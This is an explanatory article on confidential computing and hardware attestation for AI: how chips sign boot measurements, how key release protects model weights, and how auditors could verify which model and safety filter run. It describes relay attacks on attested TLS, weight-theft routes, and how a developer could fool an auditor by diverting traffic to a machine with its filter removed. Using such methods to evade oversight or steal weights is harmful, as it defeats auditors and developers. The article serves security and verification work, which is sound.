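# Hardware attestation and trusted execution for AI safety and security

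## Trusted hardware and why safety and security both want it

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip give someone elsewhere signed evidence of the software running on it. It is usually paired with trusted execution, in which the chip isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine and from the machine's administrators and owner. Cloud companies sell the two together as confidential computing. AI developers want it mainly to protect their models from theft. Auditors, regulators and designers of international agreements want to use it to check which model a company runs, and with which safeguards, without taking the company's word for it.

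### A model in someone else's data centre

Suppose an AI developer trains a language model and runs it in a cloud company's data centre. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model. A hospital sends the model patient notes to summarise. Some weeks earlier, an outside auditor tested one version of the model with a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The auditor wants to know whether that version and that filter are handling requests today.

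The auditor has no good way to confirm which version is live. The developer can say which one it is, but the auditor has to take its word. The cloud company may know little beyond which machines it rented out. Even administrator access doesn't fully settle the question, because whoever controls the operating system also controls what it displays.

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, proposes a reference design in which a model provider keeps exclusive control of its weights and source code while the model runs on a customer's premises. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, lists three parties to such a service: the model owner, the data owner, and the service provider. Running a model means multiplying its weights with the user's input, so both must be unencrypted during the computation. Methods that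 compute on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, according to the paper. On an ordinary server without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can therefore read the weights and input, along with anything else in the host machine's memory, according to *Security Model*, the documentation for AI developer Cohere's hosted service.

With the auditor and the chip vendor added, five parties matter.

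| Party | What it controls | What it wants from the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights and the software that runs them | Assurance that only approved software can read the weights |
| Operator (here the cloud company) | The machines, with physical and administrator access | A way to show customers that it cannot read their secrets |
| User (here the hospital) | The prompts and files it sends | Assurance that nobody else reads or keeps them |
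| Auditor | Nothing on the machine | Evidence of which model and safeguards are running |
| Chip vendor | The chip's design, its firmware and the keys that certify it | Customers; all the others have to trust it |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party its own powers and limits. The operator may not see unencrypted weights or decrypted memory, but everyone still relies on it to keep the service running, since it can switch the machine off at any time.

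### What the hardware does

Encryption has long protected data on disks and data crossing networks. Confidential computing extends protection to data in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, tried to standardize the vocabulary in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), which defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

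A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that hardware isolates from the machine's owner and its other software. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for assurance that unauthorized parties cannot read or change data while it is in use inside the TEE, and cannot change the code. Unauthorized parties include the operating system, the administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. Vendors promise less than this. NVIDIA, for example, does not claim that its design protects against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through timing, power use, memory traffic and other by-products of a computation.

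The isolation relies largely on encrypted memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how the processor fetches data from the memory chips and decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload. The workload operates on the decrypted data inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. In the hospital example, an administrator who dumped the server's memory would get ciphertext instead of the weights and patient notes.

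Whoever controls a lower layer of a computer can subvert the layers above it, so a protection written purely in software fails once someone tampers with the layer beneath it. Moving the protection into the chip means a customer no longer has to trust the operating system's maker or the cloud company's staff.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. One physical server can run many virtual machines, managed by a program called the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine. The hypervisor still starts it and assigns it memory, but cannot read what that memory contains.

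A sealed box can hold any program, so it helps an auditor only if the hardware records what was loaded into it. As software loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the software does. The recorded hash is called a measurement. Large systems load in stages, and each stage can measure the next before handing over control, so that the record covers the boot program, the operating system's kernel and perhaps the application. Whoever checks the record needs reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce.

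Remote attestation is a protocol in which hardware signs evidence of its identity and loaded software for someone elsewhere to check. The chip signs measurements of the software with an attestation key that the vendor has certified, and a verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with its reference values. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. They distinguish the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result, though one organization may be both. They also distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system itself. Attestation provides evidence about trustworthiness, but whoever reads the attestation report must still decide whether to trust the system.

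(The word has a looser sense in AI governance, where it can mean any technical assurance about a model's fairness, robustness or performance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the looser sense on the same page as its definition of a TEE, which invites confusion. A hardware report contains hashes and version numbers. It contains no finding about fairness.)

Every chain of measurements starts with a component that nothing else has measured. This component, together with the secret key inside it, is the root of trust, and every later check depends on it being correct. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components for which no evidence exists, so someone has to vouch for them. The chip vendor does this for today's processors.

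The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary rented server, it includes the cloud company's operating system and hypervisor. Confidential computing aims to reduce the TCB to the chip and its firmware, plus the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, calls these the manufacturer's part and the user's part. It adds that the division is less clear in practice, because cloud companies often insert their own code into the user's part.

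### From enclaves to graphics chips

According to ANSSI, an industry standard for mobile devices first formalized the TEE in 2006. By then, the broader idea of a chip that reports to outsiders on its owner's machine was already the subject of a public dispute over who controls a computer. Early designs such as Arm's TrustZone isolated code but lacked the ability that matters for AI, which is letting a remote party verify which code is running.

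Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) supplied both. According to IBM (2024), SGX became available on Intel's Xeon server processors in 2016. It protects a single process, or part of one. A programmer splits an application in two, puts the sensitive part in an encrypted region called an enclave, and leaves the rest outside to deal with the operating system. The enclave can be small, which makes its code easier to review. But rewriting applications this way was laborious, programs that needed a lot of memory ran poorly, and SGX didn't support specialized chips such as graphics processors (GPUs). Some firms built frameworks that load an entire unmodified application into the enclave, but ANSSI notes that this gives up the advantage of a small enclave.

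Confidential virtual machines isolate a whole guest operating system rather than a single process. AMD introduced them with Secure Encrypted Virtualization, whose current form is SEV-SNP. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm with its Confidential Compute Architecture. Each virtual machine gets its own encryption key, and existing software runs inside without changes to its source code. The TCB is larger than a process enclave's because it includes the guest operating system. In late 2025 ANSSI found that process enclaves were still more common in commercial use because they came first, but it expected most new development to go into virtual machines.

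Large models run on GPUs, so protecting the central processor is not enough. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that the prompts, weights and intermediate results also pass through the GPU's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The GPU can have its own TEE, including isolation, encryption and attestation, as NVIDIA's H100 does, or designers can attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE as an extension of it. With an H100, the processor and GPU can set up an encrypted channel, and a verifier can receive evidence about both chips together. The largest models run across many GPUs, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the security of the links between those GPUs.

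Vendors have since moved towards protecting whole racks, as NVIDIA has with encryption in its Rubin rack systems. VentureBeat's coverage of that encryption cited a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, in which 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. The consortium promotes the technology, so the survey may overstate adoption. In the same survey, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation.

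### Safety, security and the auditor's problem

Securing an AI system means keeping adversaries from stealing it or tampering with it, while making it safe means keeping it from causing harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. Usage varies a good deal, and they note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) argues that risk management must include the aims of both, whichever definitions one prefers.

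Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can append a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to catch random errors. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, the sender and receiver need a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the attacker lacks.

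In the hospital example, stealing the weights is a security failure, while garbling a dosage with no attacker involved is a safety failure. A security failure can also lead to a safety failure, because a thief who runs the stolen model is unlikely to keep the weapons filter on. The auditor's question involves both. Its purpose is safety, but the auditor has to guard against deliberate acts, such as a developer swapping the tested model for a cheaper one or switching off the filter to save time. A log that the developer writes is therefore no better than a checksum. The auditor needs evidence made with a key that the developer cannot use, which a signed report from the chip is meant to provide.

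### The case for a shared foundation

A report from the machine in the example contains a hash of the loaded software, which includes the filter, the program that runs the model, and a check that the weights match a particular fingerprint. The developer's key server compares the hash with its list of approved builds and, if it finds a match, sends the key that decrypts the weights. Birkholz and colleagues list this kind of key release among their standard uses of attestation. The auditor compares the same hash with that of the build tested weeks ago, and neither the developer nor the auditor has to see a patient's notes.

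But the auditor can conclude less from the report than the developer can, because the developer wrote the software and knows what it does. The auditor has to examine the source code and then establish that the running program came from it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a separate problem, additional to proving that the software is running unaltered.

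AI developers and governments both want trusted hardware. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that OpenAI listed six security measures, including GPUs that can prove their identity cryptographically and weights that stay encrypted until loading. Governments want trusted hardware because they currently have little evidence of how much computation companies use. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

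Sharing the hardware would also save time and money. There are no working prototypes yet of chips that meter their own computation for regulators. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into data centres would take four more. TEEs are already on sale, and Gloria Z observes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp build private AI services on confidential virtual machines. She hopes that commercial demand will pay for much of what an auditor needs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if model weights are decrypted only inside the boundary that protects users' queries, a thief has to break the same protections to reach either.

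Set out in steps, the argument that one foundation can serve both purposes has four premises:

1. Hardware can report truthfully what software it runs.
2. The same report can unlock secrets, such as the key to a model's weights, and inform outsiders, such as an auditor.
3. What the hardware reports bears on safety, so that someone who knows which software is running has learned something about the harm the system may do.
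4. The trust assumptions hold against the adversaries of both uses.

Each premise needs its own test. The last is easy to overlook because "adversaries" covers very different people. ANSSI classifies attackers by position: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or anyone able to coerce it. A developer protecting weights in a rented data centre worries about the operator and about thieves who break in. An auditor may suspect the developer, whose secrets the hardware protects in the first use, and a developer that owns its data centre is also the operator. Under a treaty, the suspect is a state, which Gloria Z says might get access to the machines in advance, pressure the chip vendor and use its intelligence services.

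## How a chip proves what software it is running

The same hardware can serve both developers and auditors only if it accurately reports what software it runs. The hospital needs to know what software is running before it sends the first patient note. Birkholz and colleagues give almost the same example in their attestation architecture, where a healthcare system might refuse to send electronic records to a machine unless it knows the machine is in a good state.

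The attester is the machine being checked. According to a draft standard in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a verifier judging the attester's evidence also needs reference values and endorsements, which are statements vouching for the attester.

| Role | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The confidential virtual machine, with the processor and GPU it runs on |
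| Endorser | The chip vendor, which certifies the attestation key |
| Reference value provider | The developer for the model software, the chip vendor for its firmware |
| Verifier | A checking service run by the developer, the auditor, the chip vendor or a third party |
| Relying party | The developer's key server, the hospital or the auditor |

### The key inside the chip

A chip can sign evidence only if it holds a secret that nobody else has. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each of its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, during manufacture. It says that software, firmware and the host machine never have access to the key. On AMD's processors, the firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from its own version number, according to *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). On Intel's TDX machines, a special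 enclave signs the evidence.

A valid signature shows only that someone holding a particular private key signed the report. To tie the key to a real chip, the vendor issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its products. The certificates form a chain in which the vendor's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which in turn signs the certificate for the individual chip. The verifier stores only the root public key, uses it to check each certificate in the chain, and has to trust the vendor that this key is genuine. A thief who extracted one chip's private key could sign false reports that passed all these checks.

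### Recording the boot

The measurements go into a register, a small protected slot that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend it, according to this rule:

new register = H(old register || new measurement)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and || joins two values end to end. For example, a boot may have three stages: firmware, the operating system's kernel, and the application that runs the model and its weapons filter. Their approved measurements are m1, m2 and m3. Suppose someone has altered the kernel, which changes its measurement to m2*.

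| Event | Approved boot | Boot with an altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | r0 = 0 | r0 = 0 |
| Hardware measures the firmware | r1 = H(r0 \|\| m1) | r1 = H(r0 \|\| m1) |
| Firmware measures the kernel | r2 = H(r1 \|\| m2) | r2* = H(r1 \|\| m2*) |
| Kernel measures the application | r3 = H(r2 \|\| m3) | r3* = H(r2* \|\| m3) |

The firmware measures the kernel before starting it, so m2* is already in the register when the altered kernel takes control. The altered kernel can still falsify the last entry by submitting another value, x, in place of m3. But to finish with the approved value r3, it needs an x for which H(r2* || x) equals H(r2 || m3). Because r2* differs from r2, these would be two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for a modern hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but then the firmware measures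 the kernel again.

The final value alone doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier uses the log to recompute the register entry by entry. The log needs no protection because an edited log would not reproduce the signed value. If the verifier finds an unapproved entry, it must also distrust every later one, because the software behind that entry, such as an altered kernel, could have recorded anything after that point.

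All this assumes that the operator cannot write to the register. Cloud machines often keep the boot record in a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip on a PC's motherboard, and control of the record depends on where that software runs. Sardar (2025), a security researcher at TU Dresden, compared the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds in July. Only Microsoft ran the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, and only Amazon used open-source virtual machine firmware that outsiders could rebuild. Amazon and Google let customers fetch the raw evidence directly, but Microsoft did not. He concluded that in most cases customers still have to trust the cloud company for early boot measurements, and sometimes for attestation itself.

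### From random number to verdict

With the boot record in place, a verifier can ask for a report at any time:

1. The verifier generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. Software inside the confidential virtual machine copies the nonce into a free field of the report and asks for a signature.
3. The chip's firmware, or the vendor's signing enclave, adds the measurements and the firmware version, then signs the whole report with the attestation key.
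4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain, and looks for the certificates on the vendor's list of revoked ones.
5. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent. An operator who saved a good report before changing the software fails here, because the saved report contains an older nonce.
6. The verifier compares the firmware version with the oldest it will accept, and the measurements with its reference values.

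The firmware check matters because chip vendors regularly find and fix security flaws, and an operator could reinstall an old version with a known flaw and then attack the machine through it. AMD includes the version number when deriving the signing key, so old and patched firmware on the same chip sign with different keys, and the certificate shows which version each key belongs to. The verifier still has to raise its minimum version after each fix, or it will go on accepting machines that an attacker can already break into.

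NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. That suits a developer deciding whether to send a decryption key. The auditor, who is checking software that may have been running for weeks, needs a fresh nonce for each check. Sardar and colleagues say that systems generally require continuous attestation. Even a fresh report covers only what the machine measured, so it may not reflect changes made after the software loaded.

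### Attesting a processor and a GPU together

Verifying a system that runs a large model takes at least two of these reports. The processor's report covers the confidential virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and settings. Without the GPU's report, a genuine confidential virtual machine could send the model's decrypted weights to a GPU whose protections the operator had turned off.

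The driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU, and the two agree on encryption keys. From then on, prompts and weights are encrypted when they cross the connection between the chips, so the host can access only ciphertext. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the GPU and the processor and sends both to the verifier. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, this software is an attestation agent. It contacts an outside key service, which has the same role as the developer's key server in the hospital example.

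A genuine processor report and a genuine GPU report could in principle come from different machines. The software in the virtual machine links the two reports because it communicates directly with the GPU and can block the model from starting if the GPU fails its check. The verifier knows that this software is in place because the processor's report contains its measurement. A mistake in the virtual machine's reference values therefore undermines the GPU's evidence as well.

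NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service that checks the combined evidence against a list of known good values. A customer who uses it relies on NVIDIA to certify the GPU's key, publish the approved firmware measurements and judge the result. This is convenient and may be acceptable to a developer that already trusts NVIDIA's hardware, but an inspector from a government that distrusts NVIDIA would want to run the verifier themselves.

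### Scale and cost

NVIDIA says its Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Claims that confidential computing lacks multi-GPU support are out of date for these products, though they may still be true of older ones. The H100 generation did not encrypt NVLink traffic.

Eight GPUs make up one server, and a frontier model can need many servers. NVIDIA's confidential container design, the software layer in its reference architecture, does not protect network connections between applications, so applications must set up their own secure channels. NVIDIA's announced encryption for whole Rubin racks would extend protection from a single server to a rack. A result for one vendor's server doesn't apply to Google's TPUs or other accelerators, since each needs its own root of trust and way of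 attesting alongside a processor.

NVIDIA advertises that inference with confidential computing runs at "up to 98%" of normal performance. It measured the throughput of Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, with confidential computing on and off, using an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. The results varied with input length and the number of simultaneous requests.

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token input | Throughput lost, 8,192-token input |
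|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss across the fourteen settings is just under 4%, so 96% of normal is a fairer summary than 98%. NVIDIA attributes the loss to encryption, which slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU and adds a delay each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. The delay matters most when the pieces are small. NVIDIA's engineers adjusted the serving software to reduce both effects, so an operator without those changes might see a larger loss.

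These figures come from the product's seller and cover one model on one server. They also leave out training, which moves much more data between GPUs and is the focus of most proposals for regulating computing power. For inference, though, a performance loss of a few percent is unlikely by itself to deter a developer with valuable weights.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

If a report passes every check, the hospital knows that a genuine chip somewhere has loaded the approved software. It still has to confirm that its own connection ends inside that machine.

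The hospital connects using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS shows that the server holds the right private key, while attestation shows what software a machine has loaded. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that both proofs can be valid and still belong to different endpoints. In a relay attack, an attacker who intercepts the connection passes the hospital's nonce to a genuine confidential virtual machine, collects the signed report and returns it to the hospital as the attacker's own.

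A diversion attack redirects the hospital's connection to a machine other than the intended one. That machine may be a genuine TEE running the approved software, but it is in a place where the attacker can physically tamper with it. An ordinary attestation report identifies the software but not whose building the machine is in. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium and the IETF have acknowledged diversion attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organization endorse its own machines so that clients can reject any others.

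The usual defence against relaying is attested TLS, which ties the report to the connection. The software in the virtual machine puts a value from the connection into the report's free field, and the client checks that it matches. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), for example, the client hashes the public key the server used for the connection and compares the result with the hash in the report. An attacker using a different key fails this check, and one who only forwards the encrypted traffic cannot read it because it is decrypted inside the TEE.

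Sardar and colleagues tested seven such ties by modelling them in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol's logic for attacks while assuming the underlying cryptography is sound. In all seven, the report is sent during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on keys. TLS first creates a shared secret, then a key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and finally a key that encrypts the application's data. A report tied to the data key would give the hospital what it needs, because that key protects the patient notes.

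| Value placed in the report | Where it is used | Strongest tie achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | No named product | None |
| Client's attestation nonce | No named product | None |
| Early exporter (a value TLS derives early in the handshake) | No named product | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | No named product | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named product | Shared secret |
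| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, Meta's Private Processing, the Confidential Computing Consortium's sample code | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An IETF draft, since withdrawn | Shared secret |

All seven allowed relay attacks. The researchers' own design tied the report to the handshake key but not to the data key. They explain that no design of this type is likely to do better, because the report must be sent before the server's final handshake message, and TLS computes the data key from a record that includes that message.

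The attack on the four implementations in the table requires the server's private key for the connection. An attacker who has it forwards the hospital's nonce to the genuine machine and receives a report containing that nonce and the genuine public key. The attacker presents both to the hospital and signs the handshake with the stolen key. Every check passes, and the hospital encrypts its notes to the attacker. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and describes the attacker as first extracting this key. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware.

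The affected projects responded differently. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* sets out the researchers' findings, the limits of the company's design and a plan to change it. From version 0.9.0, Cocos AI sends the report after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its sample code in July 2026, and the IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. Edgeless Systems published a security advisory the same month and later added an optional workaround, which Sardar and colleagues criticize because it relies on hardware identifiers that Edgeless supplies. As of 26 November 2026, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp, as vulnerable. This is their own assessment, in a working draft that the IETF has not endorsed, though the underlying paper passed peer review at ESORICS, a European security conference.

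The result is more serious the more likely the private key is to leak. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presented it as a possible defect in the technology as a whole. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from a company that sells its own confidential computing product, accepts the finding but correctly places the fault in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or in remote attestation. *TEE Anchor* goes further and treats designs that include the server's certificate in the report as robust, which is true as long as the private key never leaves the TEE.

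Sardar and colleagues describe several ways someone else could have the service's key. An operator might supply it from outside when the service starts, a bug might expose it, or poor random numbers might make it guessable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, although the researchers do not claim that it broke any attested TLS product. The chip signs whatever the software puts in the report's free field, so the report cannot show how the software made the key or who else has a copy.

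The recommended fix is to attest after the handshake. The client sends its nonce over the finished connection, and the machine returns a report tied to that connection's own keys. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different keys, so a report from one doesn't match the other. This adds one round trip to a check that typically happens once at startup, a small delay for removing the dependence on a single private key. Four separate projects chose a weaker design, and *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* notes that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the attack. Both facts support ANSSI's warning that confidential computing is "very difficult to use in a secure manner".

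The developer may be able to deceive the auditor without stealing a key. If the developer supplies the connection key from outside the TEE, it already has a copy. It could then keep one machine running the approved software to answer attestation requests and send the hospital's traffic to another with the filter removed. To rule this out, the auditor has to either confirm from the source code that the approved software creates the key inside the TEE and never exports it, or insist on an attestation report tied to the hospital's own connection.

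## Protecting model weights by releasing keys only to approved software

Key release uses attestation to protect a model's weights. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its systems. A separate key service, which NVIDIA calls a Key Broker Service, sends the decryption key only to servers whose attestation reports satisfy the developer's policy. Anyone who obtains the key can read the weights, but with key release nobody on the developer's staff has to handle it, and controlling a server is not enough to get it.

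### One server start

In the hospital example, the developer encrypts the weights with a weight key, then encrypts the weight key with a wrapping key that never leaves the key service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted weight key can both sit in ordinary cloud storage. The policy accepts only genuine chips with recent firmware, debugging switched off and a measurement on the approved list. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, adapted here to a confidential virtual machine, a server starts like this:

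1. The cloud company's host software starts a confidential virtual machine containing the loader, a small program that decrypts the model and runs it. The hardware measures the loader.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights into the virtual machine.
3. The loader generates a one-time key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in the attestation report before the chip signs it.
4. The loader opens a secure connection to the key service and sends the report and the encrypted weight key.
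5. The key service checks the report against the policy. If the report passes, the service decrypts the weight key, encrypts it again with the loader's one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the weight key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can let the cloud company and the hospital inspect its code. One build can also serve many models.

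Suppose a cloud administrator changes the loader to write the decrypted weights to disk. The altered loader has a different measurement, so the key service sends no key and the administrator has only the encrypted weights. Submitting a genuine report from another server doesn't help, because the key service would encrypt the weight key for that server's loader. Replacing the public key in the report invalidates the chip's signature. The administrator could also start the approved loader in debug mode, which would let them read its memory, so the policy has to explicitly forbid debug mode.

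### Who controls the key service

Changing the policy may be easier than defeating the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in the same Amazon account. A thief takes over an administrator's login, finds the stored weights and their key, edits the policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts everything without attacking a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, since it runs the key service.

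The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, so the cloud company has no part in releasing the keys. The developer then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and write the code that checks attestation reports. A mistake in that code could give the keys to a malicious loader.

A third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the keys never exist anywhere else. But some confidential virtual machines have no lasting private storage, so a key service running on one would have to run continuously and hold its keys in encrypted memory. A power failure could then destroy the keys, and any backup kept elsewhere would be another target for thieves.

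Wherever the service runs, someone has to decide which new versions of the loader may have the key. Anthropic says in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) that it is exploring having other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. If a server needed approval from two organizations, an insider at one could not release the weights alone. An auditor running one of the key servers could also block versions it had not reviewed, so the mechanism would serve safety as well as security.

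Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

### Which thieves key release stops

| Thief | Does key release stop them? |
|---|---|
| Someone who copies a disk or storage bucket | Yes, unless they later get the key or break the encryption |
| A cloud administrator who alters the loader | Yes |
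| An attacker who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor | Yes, if the hardware protects memory on both the processor and the GPU |
| Someone who can edit the policy or approve new software | No |
| An attacker who tampers with the build process | No |
| An attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program | No |
| The author of an approved program that sends data out | No |
| An insider with an unencrypted copy from training | No |
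| A competitor who trains on the model's outputs | No |

These answers assume that the TEE is secure. An attacker who physically extracts keys from the chip can defeat the protection in all three "yes" rows.

Several of the "no" rows involve software that the developer has approved. The loader must process users' prompts and messages from the host, and a bug in handling either could let an attacker run code where the weights are unencrypted. Gloria Z points out that a program that sends its data to another server, deliberately or by accident, destroys confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption. The key service cannot detect this because it only compares hashes.

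If an attacker inserts malicious code into the loader during the build, the measurement that the developer approves will include that code. The developer and the cloud company can detect this with a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the same source code into an identical binary. Each builds the loader and they compare results, though every stage from compiling to packaging has to be reproducible. If the developer retires a flawed loader but leaves its measurement in the policy, an attacker can also start the old version, let it collect the key and then exploit the flaw.

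Anthropic tries to limit these risks by keeping the trusted software small. In the system it described in June 2025, most of the inference server is untrusted, so engineers can change it often without endangering the weights. The untrusted part sends work to a small loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine and behaves like an AI chip. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, and the signature is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

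This division is sensible, but it makes the build server and its signing key very attractive targets. It also means that an auditor cannot tell from a measurement of the loader alone which programs the loader later accepts.

Some thefts bypass the key service. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model to imitate the original model's answers. In extraction, an attacker reconstructs some or all of the weights from the model's responses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists both among 38 ways to steal a model. Its suggested defences include limiting how many queries a customer can make and blocking suspicious patterns of use.

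Key release also doesn't protect unencrypted copies left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose either destroying these copies once the encrypted version is ready or doing the final training inside a TEE. Key release doesn't protect the know-how behind a model either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and that people can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

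### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main additions for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system and weights only on servers |
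| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, so that even authorized staff cannot simply copy the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on outbound data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4, with three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, which in practice means running the key service inside a TEE. It must also run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's responses.

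RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs lacked the physical protection required for SL4, and NVIDIA still does not claim to provide it. Key release on current GPUs therefore falls short of SL4 by RAND's criteria. NVIDIA now sells eight-GPU servers that support confidential computing, so RAND's other reservation, that confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production in mid-2024, looks dated.

Even so, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. They disagreed much more about what SL4 and SL5 require overall. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has since proposed a national programme to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first version of detailed requirements.

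### What key release adds to older protections

Encryption at rest protects model weights on a stolen disk, but an administrator can still read them once an ordinary server has decrypted them into memory. Key release prevents this by sending the decryption key only to a machine whose memory the administrator cannot read.

Access control decides which people and programs may use the weights. RAND recommends that at SL3 no employee have direct read access to them. It warns that even a function returning one weight at a time would let someone copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. These rules normally depend on software that an administrator, or an attacker with the same powers, can change. Key release adds a hardware-based check, but it still needs good access control over the policy and the build process.

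Limits on outbound bandwidth can slow even a thief who has already defeated every other defense. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years. A thief might not need the full file, since models often work reasonably well with their weights compressed to 4 bits each. RAND advises assuming that the thief needs at most a tenth of the file's size, and copying a tenth would still take nearly 30 years.

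The result depends heavily on how many people share the allowance. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than half of the same model and far above the 1% annual total that RAND gives as an example elsewhere.

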